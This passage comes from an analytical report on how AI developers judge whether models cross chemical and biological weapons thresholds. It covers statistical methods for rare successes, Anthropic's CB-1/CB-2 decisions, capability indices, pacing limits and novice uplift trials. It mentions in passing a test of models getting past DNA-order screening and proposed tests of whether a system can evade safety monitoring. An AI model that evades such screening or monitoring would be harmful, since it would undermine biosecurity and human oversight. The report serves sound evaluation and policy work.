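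The gain from repeated attempts also depends on feedback. McFadyen and colleagues let systems submit many answers in one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the systems learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they didn't. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates the practical benefit, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, whether or not the system could tell which one. Someone working on a step with slow or unclear feedback would also struggle to tell which attempt was right, so large gains on cyber tasks, where a system can check at once whether an attack worked, may not carry over to laboratory work.

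### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Main assumption | Tail it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full runs | About 3/p failures to put the rate below p | Runs are independent and conditions match real use | Rare success on one task |
| Milestones | A known route and a prepared start for each stage | Actors follow that route, and prepared starts match real ones | Rare success on one long task |
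| Copying promising runs | Runs that evaluators can copy midway, and a sign of progress | Some copies reach the rare event | Rare outcomes the system can already produce |
| Extreme-value forecast | Hundreds of queries with measurable elicitation probabilities | Real queries resemble test queries | Rare queries that trigger a known behaviour |
| Attempts curve | Repeated runs on many tasks | Every task has a fixed chance above zero | Tasks solved only after many tries |
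| Budget curve | Runs at several budgets, some very large | Any trend continues past the largest budget | Tasks that take the most work |

Full runs and milestones are the only methods that can put an upper limit on the probability of success when the system has never succeeded. The other methods need at least a few successes, or a probability that evaluators can measure without waiting for a success.

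The staff could therefore begin with a few runs on each of many substitute tasks, using the largest budget available. If the system succeeds at any of them, they can repeat those tasks to estimate its success rate and how that rate changes with the budget. If it always fails, they can use milestones to check whether it ever reached the part that needs the specialist's skill. Several hundred further runs make sense only on tasks where it reached that part, and only if specialists still think those tasks are close enough to the expert step for the result to matter.

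## How ability scores enter judgments about danger thresholds

After safety testing, the developer has to decide whether to release the system and with what safeguards. Several developers have tied this decision to danger thresholds, the capability levels at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. The safety staff must therefore judge whether the new system is below the threshold. Legitimate users lose access to something useful if the staff wrongly place it above, and a malicious user may get help with a catastrophe if they wrongly place it below.

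### An estimate below the line

Suppose the developer has decided to act if the system has at least a 10% chance of completing the expert step. The staff estimate the chance at 5%, with a 95% range of 1% to 23%, which is the range for a skill that has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. Although the estimate is half the threshold, there is about a 20% chance that the true value is above the threshold if the uncertainty follows a bell curve in logits.

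Whether a 20% chance is acceptable depends on the costs. If q is the chance that the system is really above the line, then treating it as above is cheaper on average when

cost of a wrong "below" ÷ cost of a wrong "above" > (1 − q) ÷ q

With q at 20%, the right-hand side is 4. A developer who thinks a wrong "below" is ten times as bad as a wrong "above" should therefore add the safeguards, even though the best estimate is only 5%. If the developer thought it twenty times as bad, the staff could justify "below" only if q were under 5%, which, with this much uncertainty, would require a best estimate of about 2.5% or lower.

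More testing can change the answer if the new items need the same skill as the expert step. Twenty such items would narrow the range to about 2% to 10%, while another thousand ordinary items would barely change q. If the estimate stayed at 5% after the twenty items, q would fall to about 3%, and "below" would be the better choice even if wrongly choosing it were 20 times as bad as wrongly choosing "above". If the estimate rose to 8%, q would be 27%.

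Wrongly judging a model to be above a danger threshold also does harm. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic, which develops Claude, cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% because the filter was stopping too much harmless work. It kept the blocks on areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm.

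Developers can reduce this drawback by giving different users different access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying system. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

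Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A system reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. The test for CB-2 is whether a well-resourced team could use the system for work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

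CB-2 thus comes close to describing a bottleneck step. This wording is recent. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an earlier version referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. Neither threshold includes a probability, so nobody can compare an estimate with a cutoff, as was possible in the example.

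Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, covers both thresholds. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-1. It treats the system as if it does, because Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier systems that already received this treatment. General ability affects the judgment here only as a reason to keep safeguards in place. If the inference is wrong, the safeguards will do some unnecessary blocking.

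The automated tests gave the following results.

| Test | Threshold | Mythos 5.1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.58 | Experts averaged 0.221 |
| Getting past DNA suppliers' order screening | CB-1 | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 targets | "Low concern" starts at 10 of 10 |
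| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Above the 75th percentile of people | 57 skilled participants since 2018 |
| Predicting whether harmless viral shells assemble | CB-2 | Above the reference | A standard protein-prediction program |

Small score differences on these tests mean little. When Anthropic updated how it runs the Virology Capabilities Test, the order of two earlier systems reversed. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic also doubts that scores on the DNA screening test indicate whether the designs would work, and plans to drop that test.

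Mythos 5.1 did well on both CB-2 tests, yet Anthropic concluded that it doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold. The company considers such tests necessary but not sufficient, and relied heavily on people who had worked with the system. Experts in chemical and biological defence developed scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 to 4. None gave it a 4, which means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

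The experts and other participants found weaknesses that the automated tests hadn't measured. The system rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design. It extended weak questions instead of challenging them, sometimes misreported findings from the literature, and confidently gave numbers that turned out to be guesses. Users who already knew the subject caught these errors more often, so the system was least reliable for people who would need it to substitute for expertise.

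One exercise is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI systems, and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists. These teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise in this scenario. With only five teams and a defensive task, we can't tell from this exercise whether the system could replace a specialist elsewhere, but it comes closer to testing that directly than any of the other evidence.

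The red-teamers mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic says the weaknesses may be worse in that version, which modestly lowers its confidence. In June 2026, it had already described its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier systems, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic restricted access to some biology capabilities in both models even though it judged both to be below CB-2.

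The system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its results from a larger exercise with two scenarios and 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted reports without the system would take 15 working days; the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the system. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again described subtle and pervasive failures of judgment.

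Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 is also below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that the company hasn't explained what higher number would have changed its decision. The complaint is fair, because the estimated time saved nearly doubled while the feasibility scores stayed low, and without a rule set in advance, an outsider can't tell which of the two should decide. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden advance before it happened.

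*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the September card, also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but criticises the evidence. The expert ratings may have come from fewer than ten people, including only three chemists. Even if none of three chemists gives the top rating, up to 63% of all such chemists might do so, at 95% confidence. The reviewers also estimate that the people who took the RNA test had two to ten times the resources of the AI system, which had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50. The cyber exercises showed that a tight token cap can make a system score far below its ability. The reviewers' greatest concern is that Anthropic published no independent assessment of these risks, although it gave outsiders access to assess other kinds of risk.

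OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two similar levels. Under the April 2025 version, a system is "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the "High" safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

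Anthropic had made the same choice two months earlier. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 explains that the company couldn't rule out that the system had reached the level requiring stronger safeguards, so it released the system with those safeguards. Both companies acted because they couldn't show that a system was below the threshold for helping novices. Anthropic has continued to judge its systems to be below the threshold for replacing specialists because of observed weaknesses, though it has added some of the safeguards anyway.

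### The capability index and the pace of development

Anthropic computes an ability score, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it introduced in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader's notes on that card, the company includes both internal and external benchmarks and follows the scores over time.

Anthropic doesn't list the index among its evidence for CB-1 or CB-2 in the September card. The index's main use is to show whether progress is speeding up, which matters for a different threshold on AI systems that automate AI research. Ho and colleagues also proposed using their method to detect accelerations. A single score suits this purpose better, because an acceleration in general ability would show up across many benchmarks.

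The index has recently become part of a debate about slowing development. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a system predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Developers would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI published its own figures for 13 systems. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

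Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of the index.

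| OpenAI system | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable system. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a system's minimum capabilities but not its maximum. He suggests combining three measures: a capability score, such as the index, taken after all training; direct tests of whether a system can evade safety monitoring; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies to check the numbers.

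Others see more value in a loss limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it would help, although companies could game it and keep improving their systems through later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds loss useful but notes that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give at least as much attention to how much of the development work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

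Whichever measure developers choose, these proposals concern general capability, and limiting that only loosely limits success on the expert step. Going from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 index points. If Anthropic's scale matches Epoch's, that gain equals 1.8 logits on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 4.6 on one with ARC-AGI's. A 1% chance of success on a step would rise to about 6% in the first case and about 50% in the second. Nobody knows which slope, if either, applies to the expert step. A limit would still delay progress on that step, since a specialised skill usually improves as general ability does.

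### Can a score rule danger out?

There are three views of what an ability score should do in a threshold decision. The most modest is that staff should use it to decide when to look more closely. Anthropic's practice partly fits this view, since the company may skip expensive work such as trials with human participants for a system that doesn't advance the frontier. *Section 2*, another set of reader's notes, describes a related rule in the company's 2026 policy, which requires Anthropic to discuss how a new system changes the previous risk assessment if the system is significantly more capable than its predecessors.

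Developers can set a trigger cautiously because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. In the example, suppose the staff test more closely whenever ability scores imply at least a 1% chance of success at the step. A system just under that mark would have only about a 0.3% chance of really being above the 10% line. If the step's difficulty is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2 logits, that chance rises to 14%, so the trigger would have to be much lower. A system trained heavily on laboratory work could also be dangerous without exceeding the best existing systems in general ability, so its developer should test it closely whatever its score.

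The second view treats the score as one input among several. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) supports this with a review of 56 sources covering 16 kinds of measurement, which found no single score that could replace the rest. Costa also audited separate public evidence on 62 systems. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, and Costa cautions that these aren't independent confirmations because they share tasks and methods. The same caution applies when staff combine evidence such as an index, a time horizon and a set of exam scores. These may all reflect the same general ability, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the expert step than it seems.

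The third and most ambitious view is that a low enough score can rule out danger. This can be reasonable for a system far weaker than the step requires. To be 97.5% sure that the system's true chance of success is below 10%, the staff would need an estimate of about 2% or lower. If they are also unsure of the step's difficulty, as above, they would need an estimate of about 0.15% or lower. Many small systems could meet that standard, but leading systems, for which the decision matters most, probably couldn't.

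In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that no evaluation can provide an upper bound on what a system can do. Completing a task shows that a system is capable of it, but a system may fail because evaluators have not found the right instructions, tools or further training. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

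Benchmarks used to offer some reassurance because the best systems failed so many items. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had maxed out the tests Anthropic had used to show that earlier systems couldn't automate a junior researcher's work. The company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own staff, who said the system couldn't automate that work. New tests take months to build, and the next system may pass them soon after they are ready, as happened with the UK's Zero Energy cyber range.

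Barnett and Thiergart concede that for misuse, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at drawing out a system's abilities, and don't need to find everything it could ever do. A developer can test a version without safety training and can train it further on the dangerous task. An outsider can do neither without the system's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the developer's best specialists fail under these conditions, an amateur will probably fail too. But Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations reach this standard. The argument is also much weaker when the attacker is a state with its own specialists, and it fails if the weights are public or stolen.

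Another reply is that a developer doesn't need an upper bound on a system's ability if it assumes the worst. Once Anthropic treats its systems as having CB-1 capabilities, the question becomes whether its filters, access controls and security are good enough. This avoids a judgment that the tests can't support, but it works only while the safeguards hold. A developer that releases a system's weights can't rely on filters that users can remove.

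*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests, as a compromise, that developers could define warning levels below CB-2, since Anthropic already adds protections before a system clearly crosses that threshold. The levels would be based on how far a system reduces particular bottlenecks, which would suit the available evidence better than a single yes-or-no threshold. They would also address Mowshowitz's complaint, provided that developers chose them before seeing the results.

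Barnett and Thiergart are right that failure on a benchmark can't establish safety against every possible user. Evaluators can still put an upper limit on a system's success at a hard step for a stated kind of actor, budget and set of tools, but they have to test that step directly. For a leading system, they can't derive the limit from a general ability score.

### Trials with novices

Expert-built tasks, such as Anthropic's long virology tasks and RNA test, fill part of the gap. The outside reviewers want more automated tests aimed at bottlenecks. Such tests measure what the AI system can do, whereas CB-1 concerns what a person can do with its help. A trial with human participants can measure that directly.

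The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the basic design. Evaluators ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps in an attack, then compare how often those with access to the AI system succeed and how often those without it do. Assigning people at random makes it unlikely that one group starts with much more skill than the other.

The results depend on what the participants have to produce. In Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the system averaged 63%, and those with only the internet averaged 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. The effect was large, but the groups were small. The participants also did no laboratory work, so the trial couldn't show whether they could have carried out their plans.

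From June to August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless biology tasks in a laboratory. Together, the tasks resembled part of a virologist's work. One group could use AI systems and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The central series of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the other group (about five).

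The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

This is good evidence that AI models with strong scores on biology tests didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence of a safe upper limit on how much AI can help, because so few people completed the series that the results are compatible with AI help nearly tripling the completion rate or cutting it by more than three-quarters. A trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6% to 12%.

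The trial also took place more than a year ago, and leading systems have improved a lot since then. A laboratory trial takes months to plan and run, so its results will often describe systems that developers have already replaced. To apply an old result to a new system, the staff would have to extrapolate from the growth in ability scores, which brings back the problem the trial was supposed to avoid. They could shorten the delay by recruiting participants and preparing tasks before a system is ready, and by reusing the same tasks in each trial.

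Trials with novices are also less relevant to CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams that lack one rare specialist. A trial for that threshold would compare skilled teams that have the AI system with similar teams that have a human specialist. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise had something like this design, but it had only five teams, and all of them used AI. A larger version would be hard to run because it would need many of the world-leading specialists whose scarcity defines CB-2.
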